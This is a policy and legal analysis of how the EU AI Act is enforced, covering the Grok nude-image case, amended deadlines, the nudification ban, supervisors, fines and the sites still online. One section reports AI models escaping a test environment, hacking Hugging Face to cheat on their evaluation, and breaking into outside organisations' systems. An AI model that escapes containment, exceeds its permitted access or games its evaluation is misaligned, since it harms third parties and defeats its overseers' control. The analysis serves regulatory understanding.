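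For Grok on X, the Commission would start with X's risk report and the auditor's opinion. While examining them, the officials responsible for the DSA may ask the AI Office whether the provider has done an assessment under the AI Act, what the assessment found, and whether one of the prohibitions applies. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. A system that lacks adequate safeguards can therefore still fall under the ban, even if the DSA report is good.

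The original AI Act took a similar approach to models. Under recital 118, if the DSA's risk framework covers a model, authorities should presume that its provider meets the Act's corresponding duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA doesn't address. Both recitals are meant to spare companies from doing the same work twice.

The arrangement depends on what the platform chooses to include in its report. X left Grok out of three reports in a row. If the AI Office starts with a report that doesn't mention the system, it will have to learn about the risk from journalists, researchers or victims, as it did in January 2026. Vergnolle wants the Commission to use the Grok case to establish that platforms can't exclude integrated services as they please, which would make recital 32 much more useful.

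The recital also allows officials to use information from a DSA investigation to enforce the AI Act, or the other way round, only if the company agrees. If X gave the Commission internal tests in the DSA case showing how often Grok produces nude pictures, the AI Office could not use them to prove a breach of the ban without X's consent. It would have to request the tests again or run its own. If both cases end in fines for the same conduct, the authorities must take each other's penalties into account so that the total stays proportionate.

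## From what date does each duty apply?

The duties in the AI Act start on different dates, and the Digital Omnibus on AI moved several of them in July 2026. The timetable is now:

| Date | What starts | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions and the AI literacy duty | Providers and deployers of any AI system |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk | Providers of models released from that date |
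| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties | The same providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties | Providers and deployers of chatbots, generators and similar systems |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on certain sexual imagery | Providers and deployers |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking by older generators | Providers of generators released before 2 August 2026 |
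| 2 August 2027 | Duties for older general-purpose models | Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III | Providers and deployers |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | Providers and deployers |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems meant for public authorities | Providers and deployers |

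Articles 111 and 113 of the Act set the dates, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended several of them. *Article 111* sets a separate deadline of 31 December 2030 for AI in the EU's own large IT systems, such as its visa database, if the AI was in place before August 2027.

Almost every date relevant to the ordinary photo-editing app has passed, except August 2027, which matters if its model is general-purpose and came out before August 2025. The campaign tool is a high-risk system, so its main duties don't start until December 2027.

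### How the high-risk dates moved

Under the original Act, the high-risk duties would have started on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing both dates, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026).

At first, the European Commission proposed that the duties start after a transition period, which would begin once it confirmed that enough standards and other support tools were available. The proposal also set a latest start date, which for Annex III was 2 December 2027, 16 months after the original date.

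This would have made planning difficult, because a company preparing a launch for the summer of 2027 couldn't have known whether it would need a conformity assessment by then. That depended on a decision the Commission hadn't made yet. In March 2026 the European Parliament proposed fixed dates instead, to make the timing predictable: 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Annex III date was the latest that the Commission's plan would have allowed. Negotiators kept both dates in the compromise of May 2026.

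The EU published the amendment on 24 July 2026, nine days before the old deadline of 2 August. EU laws usually enter into force on the twentieth day after publication, as the AI Act did. Under that rule, the amendment would have taken effect on 13 August, and the high-risk duties for Annex III would have applied for 11 days before stopping again. To avoid this, the legislators made the amendment enter into force on the third day after publication, 27 July, as a matter of urgency.

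The final text gives generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the machine-readable marking duty. Parliament had proposed 2 November. The text does not otherwise postpone the transparency duties.

### The reasons for the delay and the case against it

According to Recital 2 of the amending regulation, the start was postponed mainly because the standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were late, which made compliance a heavier burden than the legislators expected. Recital 40 adds that keeping the original date could have raised costs by more than was justified.

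These are real problems, especially for small companies. Without a standard, the maker of recruitment software has to work out for itself what the Act expects, and may have to redo much of the work when the standard appears. The maker of a medical device may need a notified body to check its AI, and that body must first show it is competent to do so.

But the recitals are mostly about the costs to companies, while the delay harms other people. A better standard in 2028 won't help someone whom a badly tested recruitment system rejects in 2027. In any election before December 2027, parties can use image tools like the campaign tool even if the provider hasn't assessed the risks under Article 9.

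The delay also treats companies unevenly. A provider that hired staff and tested its product in time for August 2026 has spent money that a competitor could save by waiting. After one postponement, other companies may reasonably wonder whether the new dates are firm and put off preparing.

The guidance may also not be ready this time. Under Recital 40, the Commission should have support measures in place "in due time", but the duties will now start even if it doesn't. The standard for Article 9 is due at the end of March 2027 at the earliest. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties begin, to publish guidance on how providers should monitor their products after release. For the transparency duties, the Commission adopted its final guidelines on 20 July 2026, only 13 days before the duties applied, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

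The case for delay is strongest where a provider depends on an outside body. It is weaker for risk management under Article 9, because a company can list the ways its product could hurt people and test for them without a finished standard. The legislators postponed all the main high-risk duties together, though they could have kept the original date for Article 9 and postponed only the conformity assessment.

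### High-risk systems already on the market

The delay also means that more systems will qualify for the exemption in Article 111(2), which covers high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start. A system loses the exemption if its design changes significantly.

Suppose the company sells the first copy of its campaign tool to an Austrian party on 1 October 2027, two months before the duties start:

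| Date | What happens | Do the high-risk duties apply to the tool? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2027 | First sale | No, they haven't started |
| 2 December 2027 | The duties start | No, the tool was already on the market |
| March 2028 | The company sells the same version to 200 local party branches | No |
| June 2028 | It fixes a bug that made the tool crash | No, the design is essentially the same |
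| February 2029 | It replaces the image model with one that makes realistic videos of candidates | Yes |

The sales in March 2028 are exempt because recital 39 applies the exemption by "type and model". If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit before the start date, it can keep selling units of the same design without additional certification. Selling one copy on 1 December 2027 could therefore exempt thousands of later copies.

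For the video version, the company has to comply fully, including with Article 9 and the conformity assessment. Less obvious changes will cause disputes. Article 111(2) refers to "significant changes" in the design, while recital 39 in one place allows continued sales only as long as the design "remains unchanged". The Article prevails over the recital, so a small repair shouldn't end the exemption. Recital 177 of the original Act treats a significant change as roughly equivalent to a "substantial modification", which requires a new conformity assessment for newer systems.

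This gives providers a reason not to change old products. The company might put off adding a better filter to the campaign tool if it feared the change would count as significant. But customers expect software to improve, so most providers will probably lose the exemption within a few years.

*Article 111, EU AI Act* gives the original cut-off as 2 August 2026 for all high-risk systems. The amendment moved it to the new start dates, 16 months later for Annex III and two years later for regulated products. Any system that providers release in between can now qualify for the exemption, so the duties may never apply to it. This is perhaps the best argument against the delay.

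The exemption is shorter for systems intended for public authorities. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems have not changed. For example, a company that sold exam-grading software to state schools in 2025 has until then. The legislators did not move this date when they delayed the Annex III duties, so the time between the start of those duties and this deadline fell from four years to two years and eight months.

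### Models and generators already on the market

Older general-purpose models have a fixed deadline instead of an open-ended exemption. For example, if a model above the threshold for systemic risk was released on 15 July 2025, its provider has until 2 August 2027 to comply. The provider of such a model released a month later, on 15 August 2025, had to comply immediately. The 2027 deadline applies to Grok 4.

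By August 2027 many of the older models will have few users left, so providers may withdraw them. Those that remain on the market will have to meet the same duties as new models, even if their design has not changed.

The legislators gave providers four months to add machine-readable marking to systems already on the market, so that they could adapt without disrupting the market (recital 38). An image generator released in 2024 did not have to mark its pictures until 2 December 2026, but one released on 3 August 2026 had to mark them from the first day.

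### Does the ban cover generators that were already online?

Many of the products that prompted the ban were released before it. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU after the ban took effect. Grok's photo editor dates from December 2025. If the ban covered only new releases, it would miss much of the problem it was meant to solve. Yet the Act contains no transition rule for products released before the ban, and its wording leaves some doubt about whether they are covered.

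The doubt comes from the three acts that Article 5 prohibits: placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. Placing on the market covers only the *first* release in the EU. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the Commission's guidelines interpret "use" to cover any later moment in the system's life.

Suppose a provider placed a photo app with poor filters on the market in May 2025, when doing so was legal. On a strict reading, leaving the app online after 2 December 2026 isn't a second placing on the market. The prohibition on use doesn't clearly cover the provider either, because it applies only to deployers who use a system for the purpose of making the banned material. The provider might therefore not be in breach.

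A dedicated nudification website benefits less from the strict reading. Its operator runs the system on its own servers to produce such pictures, so it is arguably using the system for the prohibited purpose every day. The doubt is greatest for general image generators.

The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret the original prohibitions broadly. The Belgian law firm Simont Braun explains in *Boundaries Of AI* (2026) that Article 5 applies to all AI systems in the EU, regardless of when they entered the market. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* reports the same position but qualifies it with "in principle".

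But these guidelines don't settle the question, because, as Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, points out, they don't cover the new bans. The broad view is also easier to defend for the original prohibitions, which have no equivalent limit on "use". A firm that bought a social-scoring system in 2023 can breach Article 5 by running it today, so it matters little when the provider first sold it.

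Article 111(2) gives some support for applying the new ban to older generators. Its exemption for older high-risk systems applies "without prejudice" to Article 5, and it refers to the provision that now contains the ban's start date. The campaign tool's exemption from the high-risk duties therefore doesn't extend to the ban. It would be strange if the ban could apply to an old campaign tool but not to an old photo app, which has no exemption. However, Article 111(2) only concerns high-risk systems, and it doesn't define what counts as placing a system on the market.

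The new rule on marking can support either side. Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act beyond high-level overviews* had already described Article 111 as puzzling, because a literal reading seemed to exclude older systems from the transparency duties if they weren't high-risk. The legislators then gave older generators a deadline for marking, which suggests they thought the Act covers older systems unless it exempts them, since a system outside the rules wouldn't need extra time. A provider could reply that the legislators were able to include older generators explicitly and did so only for marking.

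Another argument comes from Recital 39, which treats the sale of each unit as a separate event but makes an exception for high-risk systems, for which only the first unit of a type matters. The ban has no such exception, so every copy sold after 2 December could count as newly placed on the market. This argument works fairly well for an app that people download, but less well for a website, where all users share one system on the provider's servers.

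The ban's purpose clearly suggests that it covers older generators. Recital 11 cites the spread of existing nudification apps as the reason for acting urgently. The legislators also left more than four months between the amendment's entry into force and the start of the ban, which would most help companies with products already on the market. The law firm Paul Weiss seems to assume that older generators are covered, since it tells clients in *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* that the prohibited practices "must have ceased by 2 December 2026".

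However, the ban carries the Act's highest fines, and courts are reluctant to punish companies by stretching a defined term. The question is unsettled, but the better view is probably that the ban covers older generators still on offer, because otherwise a general image generator released before 2 December 2026 could stay online indefinitely without adequate safeguards. A careful provider would assume that it does. The problem will shrink as providers replace their products, since a genuinely new version released after 2 December is a new system on any reading.

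### When a duty binds and when authorities can enforce it

A company can be breaking the Act before anyone has the power to fine it. For example, Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the chapter on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025 "with the exception of Article 101", the Article on fines. That Article applies from August 2026.

Suppose a company released a model with systemic risk on 1 October 2025 without assessing its risks. It was in breach from that day, but the Commission couldn't fine it until 2 August 2026. If the assessment was still missing on that date, the breach was continuing and the Commission could act. If the company had withdrawn the model in June 2026, a fine would be much harder to justify, because EU law generally doesn't allow penalties that weren't available when the conduct took place.

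The original prohibitions had a shorter gap of six months, from February to August 2025. Simont Braun argues they still had legal force during that time, because people affected by a prohibited system could ask a national court for an injunction. Authorities may not act as soon as such a gap ends. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that about a year after those prohibitions took effect, no authority had announced any action under them.

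The ban on sexual imagery began on 2 December 2026, and providers can be fined for any breach from that date because the rules on penalties were already in force. The European Commission confirms that individuals and organisations can also go directly to court.

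## Who enforces the duties, and what have they done so far?

Someone who finds a fake nude of herself online will probably complain to an authority before considering court. Which authority can act depends on who made the AI system and whether the system is part of a large platform.

### Who supervises whom

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models throughout the EU. In July 2026, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU amended Article 75 to also give it sole responsibility for supervising some AI systems. It supervises a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both. It also supervises any system that is built into, or qualifies as, a very large online platform or search engine.

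National market surveillance authorities supervise most other systems. Each member state must appoint at least one, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions.

| AI system | Supervisor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot running on its developer's own general-purpose model | AI Office | One company made both |
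| Grok's account on X | AI Office | It is part of a very large platform |
| A photo app running on another company's model | National authority | Different companies made the app and the model |
| A nudification website running on a downloaded open model | National authority | Different companies made the website and the model |
| A chatbot that European Parliament staff use at work | European Data Protection Supervisor | An EU institution uses it |

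National authorities supervise most nudification websites under the ban on sexual imagery, while the AI Office supervises the best-known chatbots. Köver's description of the national authorities as the ban's supervisors is therefore only partly right.

For the photo-editing app, whose maker also trained the image model, the supervisor depends on whether the model counts as general-purpose. The AI Office probably supervises the app if training took more than 10^23 operations; otherwise, a national authority probably does. National authorities supervise some systems even when the same company made the model and the system, including AI in regulated products, AI for critical infrastructure or the courts, and certain systems that police, border authorities and banks provide.

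The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. If an advertising agency in Lyon deliberately uses Grok to make a fake nude of an actress, the French authority deals with the agency and the AI Office deals with Grok's provider.

In a March article on the proposed amendments, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) called this a further centralisation of enforcement. A large company gets one supervisor for its chatbot instead of 27. But a national authority that first hears of a problem with the chatbot can't fine the provider. It has to send the AI Office a reasoned request. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, which is much longer than the nine days in which Grok posted most of its sexualised images.

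The same division applies to complaints. The AI Office has an online complaint tool, but only for the systems it supervises. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that the tool doesn't accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties on general-purpose models. Companies that build on a model can report breaches of those articles through a separate European Commission channel, and people who work with a provider can use a whistleblower tool. A victim can therefore complain about a chatbot's poor safeguards, but she can't use these channels to complain that the company never assessed its model's systemic risks.

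### Which national authorities are working

Member states had to appoint their authorities by 2 August 2025, but it is unclear how many of the 27 now have one that can handle a case. A year after the deadline, the European Commission was still reminding them, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), that effective enforcement depends on properly designating these authorities and giving them enough resources.

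Germany gave the job of enforcement to the Bundesnetzagentur, its regulator for telecoms and energy networks, in the summer of 2026. Köver reports that the agency received more than 40 new staff positions for this. Ireland's AI Office was five months old when the ban on sexual imagery began, according to NewsIreland.EU. Austria had not named an authority by that day, according to the country's Green party (Grüne, 2026).

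NewsIreland.EU expects the Irish office to play a leading role in enforcement because Google and Meta have their European headquarters in Ireland. The amended Article 75 makes this less likely, since the AI Office supervises chatbots that these companies build on their own models. The Irish office can still carry out inspections in Ireland on the AI Office's behalf.

### What the AI Office can do about a system

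The AI Office's powers over systems are in Articles 75a to 75d. Suppose it suspects that a chatbot's safeguards against fake nudes are inadequate.

The Office can begin by asking the provider for information, such as its test results. The provider may decline a "simple request", but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. If the Office makes the request by formal decision, the provider must reply and can be fined for an incomplete answer. The Office can also order the provider to give it access to the system, explain how the system works and keep relevant documents. For a suspected breach of the ban, access may be the most useful of these powers, because the Office can then try to produce the images itself with photographs of consenting adults.

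Officials may inspect the company's premises, copy its records, question staff and seal rooms. If national law requires a court's permission, the Office has to get it first. Officials can enter only premises in the EU.

The provider may offer commitments, for example to block every edit that removes clothing. The Office can make these binding and close the case, then reopen it if the provider breaks them. Otherwise, the Office sends the provider preliminary findings, allows it to respond, and decides whether the provider broke the law. The Office can then order changes, impose a fine or take the system off the market. Before restricting or withdrawing a system, it must notify the national authorities concerned. It must publish its decisions and name the companies involved.

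If a company ignores an order, the Office can add a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion a year, the limit would be about €2.7 million a day:

€20 billion / 365 × 0.05 ≈ €2.7 million

The EU's general market surveillance law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, gives national authorities most of the same basic powers. Their procedures and penalties depend partly on national law.

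### Can the Commission evaluate models before release?

The AI Office exercises the Commission's powers over general-purpose models under Articles 91 to 93. Under Article 91, it can demand the model's documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model using a programming interface or the source code. Under Article 93, it can request that the provider reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

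*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the Act does not clearly give it that power.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the provider's information isn't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It doesn't say that the model must already be on the market. A provider has to notify the Commission of a very large model well before launch, so the Office could know about it in time to evaluate it first. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before release, and a provider could argue that the Office therefore can't evaluate an unreleased model. The Act doesn't require a provider to delay a launch while the Office evaluates the model.

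The Commission can evaluate the previous version, which is already on the market, or ask for early access to the new one. Many companies might agree, if only to avoid trouble after launch. This arrangement is still much weaker than the one for new medicines, which companies can't sell until a regulator approves them.

The AI Office has a formal role before release for a small group of high-risk systems. If a system under its supervision needs an outside conformity assessment, the Office is responsible for that assessment and has a notified body carry it out. This could apply to a face recognition system that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It won't apply to ordinary image generators, because they aren't high-risk.

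### How high the fines can go

Breaching the ban carries a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect with fines up to €35M*. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, including those on labelling AI-made images and those on general-purpose models. Giving an authority false information carries a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%.

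For small and medium-sized companies, Article 99 caps fines at the lower of the two figures instead of the higher. These companies have fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million.

Suppose a large company with a turnover of €20 billion offers an image generator with inadequate safeguards. Seven percent of its turnover is €1.4 billion, which is more than €35 million, so its maximum fine is €1.4 billion. Suppose instead that a nudification website has 12 staff and a turnover of €2 million. Seven percent of its turnover is €140,000, and because the lower amount applies to small companies, that is its maximum fine.

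The 2026 amendments extended the lower limit to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the small-company category but have fewer than 750 staff. The extension covers most duties but not the ban:

| Company | Annual turnover | Maximum fine for breaching the ban | Maximum for most other duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | €20 billion | €1.4 billion | €600 million |
| Small mid-cap | €120 million | €35 million | €3.6 million |
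| Small company | €2 million | €140,000 | €60,000 |

A medium-sized company with a turnover of €50 million can be fined at most €3.5 million for breaching the ban, but the maximum rises to €35 million once it outgrows that category. The lower maximum doesn't apply to fines for breaching the duties on general-purpose models, which come under a separate Article.

These fines are maximums, and an authority has to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether it was intentional. The rule for small companies makes sense for a start-up that labels its images badly, but much less for a nudification website, which might earn €140,000 in less than a month. An order to leave the market would matter more to such a site than the fine, if the authority could enforce it.

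### The first requests for information

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The requests suggest the Office now expects companies to have worked out which rules apply to them, written their documentation and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55.

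The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Article 75a defines that term only for AI systems, where it means a request that the company may decline. Stan reports that a model provider can be fined just for refusing to answer.

The Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen said in October that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The questions about monitoring are the most likely to bring up sexual images, because a company that tracks misuse of its chatbot should have records of how often people try to use it to undress someone in images.

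### Does the Act apply to internal testing?

The AI Office also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems, according to Constantin's *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). Constantin reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office considered them insufficient.

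In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes how the models used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face to cheat on their evaluation. In another case, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

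Constantin reports that lawyers doubt whether the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and testing before release. The models were being tested when they broke out, so on this view the companies may have violated other laws but not the AI Act.

There are two decent replies. First, the exemption covers only activity before release, so it doesn't obviously protect a company that is testing a model it already sells. Stan calls one of the OpenAI models its flagship, and if that model was already available in the EU, OpenAI would find it hard to rely on the exemption for it. Second, Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that come from a model's development, and that requirement would mean little if the exemption covered all development.

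The lawyers have the stronger case when nobody outside the company has used the model. Article 55 applies to providers, and a company generally becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the market. The AI Office could still ask how a company secures its laboratory, since that is some evidence of how it handles the risks of the models it sells, but it would find it much harder to fine the company for one failed test of an unreleased model.

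The outcome will affect image generators too. If the exemption is broad, a company can test an unreleased generator without having to comply with the AI Act, although criminal law still applies. The AI Office couldn't require the company to share those tests until the generator was released.

### How many people do this work

The AI Office's evaluation unit, which is responsible for checking the work of companies that train the most advanced models, had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, according to Stan. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, help the unit. The amended Article 75 added many AI systems to the Office's workload. The legislators required that the Office receive adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", which means that the money isn't guaranteed.

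National authorities have to deal with many small companies, many of which they may never have heard of. From December 2027 they will also have to supervise most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. Germany's 40 or so new posts have to cover all of this work, including nudification apps.

### The nudification sites that stayed online

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible. Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz wrote it for Indicator, a publication about digital deception, after checking the sites from Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. Grüne also credits the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, for which Shultz has written. According to NewsIreland.EU, Green members of the European Parliament commissioned the research. Those politicians had campaigned for the ban and want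 it enforced, but others can verify the finding by trying to open the sites.

The ten sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026 and more than 38 million worldwide. A year earlier, Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted just over 10 million visits to ten leading sites in one month. The two lists may include different sites, so the increase only roughly indicates growth.

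Mantzarlis and Shultz also tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of a person who doesn't exist, to avoid violating anyone's privacy. No site rejected the picture because of its content. Eight started to undress it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

This test doesn't quite prove a breach of the ban, because a nude picture of an invented adult is legal. In theory, a site could recognise that nobody real was in the picture and let it through. That is very unlikely for sites whose main protection seems to be a checkbox where users confirm they have consent, but an authority would still need better evidence. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full access to how these sites process pictures, or letting testers use real photographs donated for the purpose.

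An official could now run a similar test by uploading a photograph of a colleague who has agreed to it, without telling the site about the agreement. If the site checked only the box before producing a nude, the test would show that its safeguard doesn't work.

One site, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to be offline by the afternoon of 2 December. It is unclear whether an authority intervened or the operator shut it down voluntarily. NewsIreland.EU reports no action by any national authority. Three days after the ban began, it is too early to call the lack of reported action a failure.

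The best-known earlier case relied on data protection law. In October 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the nudification service Clothoff to stop processing Italian users' data, as MLex's *Clothoff fake nudity AI tool banned from using Italian users' personal data* (2025) reports. The order was temporary and took effect at once, which shows that an authority can act quickly against such a service.

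The Austrian MEP Lena Schilling, who has been targeted with deepfakes, compared a ban without enforcement to a speed limit without speed cameras. She and her Dutch colleague Kim van Sparrentak want the Commission to act immediately. For most of these sites, though, they would have to demand this of national governments, including Austria's.

### Why the operators are hard to reach

The ban applies to providers outside the EU, but an authority that wants to fine one needs its name, its address and assets it can collect from. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the harm from sexual deepfakes occurs on small sites, often offshore. If the operator is anonymous, has no staff in Europe and takes payment through intermediaries, the authority may not know where to send a notice.

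The Act requires foreign providers of high-risk systems, and most foreign providers of general-purpose models, to appoint a representative in the EU whom authorities can contact. The operator of a nudification website is usually neither kind of provider, so it doesn't need a representative. It can also move the site to a new web address within hours.

Authorities still have some powers under the market surveillance regulation. They may buy a product under a false identity to collect evidence and demand information from other companies about who owns a website. If they have no other effective way to remove a serious risk, they can order a website's operator to remove content. If the operator doesn't comply, they can require internet companies to restrict access to the site. People can get round a block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country, but many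 casual users, including most schoolchildren, probably wouldn't bother.

If a national authority restricts a system because it breaches one of the Act's prohibitions, and neither another member state nor the Commission objects within 30 days, the other member states have to take similar measures. In principle, even a small authority could therefore get a site restricted throughout the EU.

### App stores, hosts and payment firms

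A nudification site also needs other companies, which are much easier to find than its operator, and many of them have offices in the EU. Mantzarlis found that the ten sites relied on large companies such as Google and Cloudflare, which protects websites and speeds them up. At least two sites sent users' photographs to a model labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In the year before the ban, Indicator found more than 25,000 advertisements for such tools on Meta's platforms, and users could log in to six of the ten leading sites with a Google account.

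The ban doesn't bind app stores or search engines directly, because it applies to providers and deployers, and an app store usually just passes on somebody else's product. But it helps indirectly. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), "illegal content" includes offers of illegal products and services, so an app store or search engine that helps people find a banned app has an illegal offer on its service.

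The European Commission used this link on the first day, 2 December, when it sent requests for information under the DSA to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked whether they had properly assessed the risk of contributing to gender-based violence, and what they were doing to stop people, including children, from downloading illegal apps. The requests don't mean the companies have broken the law.

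Search engines may be a more useful target than app stores. In November 2025, the Dutch organisation Offlimits (2025) found no apps specifically for making nudes in the Apple and Google stores, but Google's first results led to pages that reviewed and promoted nudification websites. Indicator reported at about the same time that nudification tools often had apps in both stores. Both findings could be true if the apps were advertised as something else, such as ordinary photo editors.

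| Company | What it gives a nudification site | What authorities can do now |
|---|---|---|
| App store | Downloads | Use the DSA, as the Commission has begun to do |
| Search engine | Visitors | Use the DSA if it is very large |
| Social network | Advertising | Use the DSA |
| Host or network company | A working website | Report illegal content, or order access restrictions as a last resort |
| Payment firm | Income | Mostly ask it to stop |

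Payment firms are the biggest gap in this list. Schilling criticises Visa and Mastercard as well as Google, but the AI Act does not specifically require card companies to refuse such customers. They could refuse them voluntarily, and a site that can't accept cards would lose many of its paying users, though some would switch to cryptocurrency.

Shultz and colleagues want the law to also require app stores, payment providers, hosts and the companies that register web addresses to check whom they serve, and to make them liable if they fail to prevent abuse. They want search engines to remove every result for a website once authorities have seized its address. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament, and for 26 of them, the search engine still listed pages from sites that were already offline.

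Shultz and colleagues also found 22 members on "gateway" pages, which show a politician's biography or portrait next to a link to a nudification tool. These pages contain no AI system and perhaps no nude images, so the ban doesn't clearly cover them. The researchers want the rules to include such pages.

Hosts of AI models could do more as well. According to The Next Web, AI Forensics studied Spaces, small apps that people can run directly on Hugging Face. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited checked their own output, and most of those it tested could make non-consensual intimate images. Hugging Face's rules already forbid such images. Because a Space includes an interface, it seems to count as an AI system, so the AI Act's ban could apply to whoever publishes it. If an authority can't identify the publisher, it still knows that Hugging Face hosts the app.
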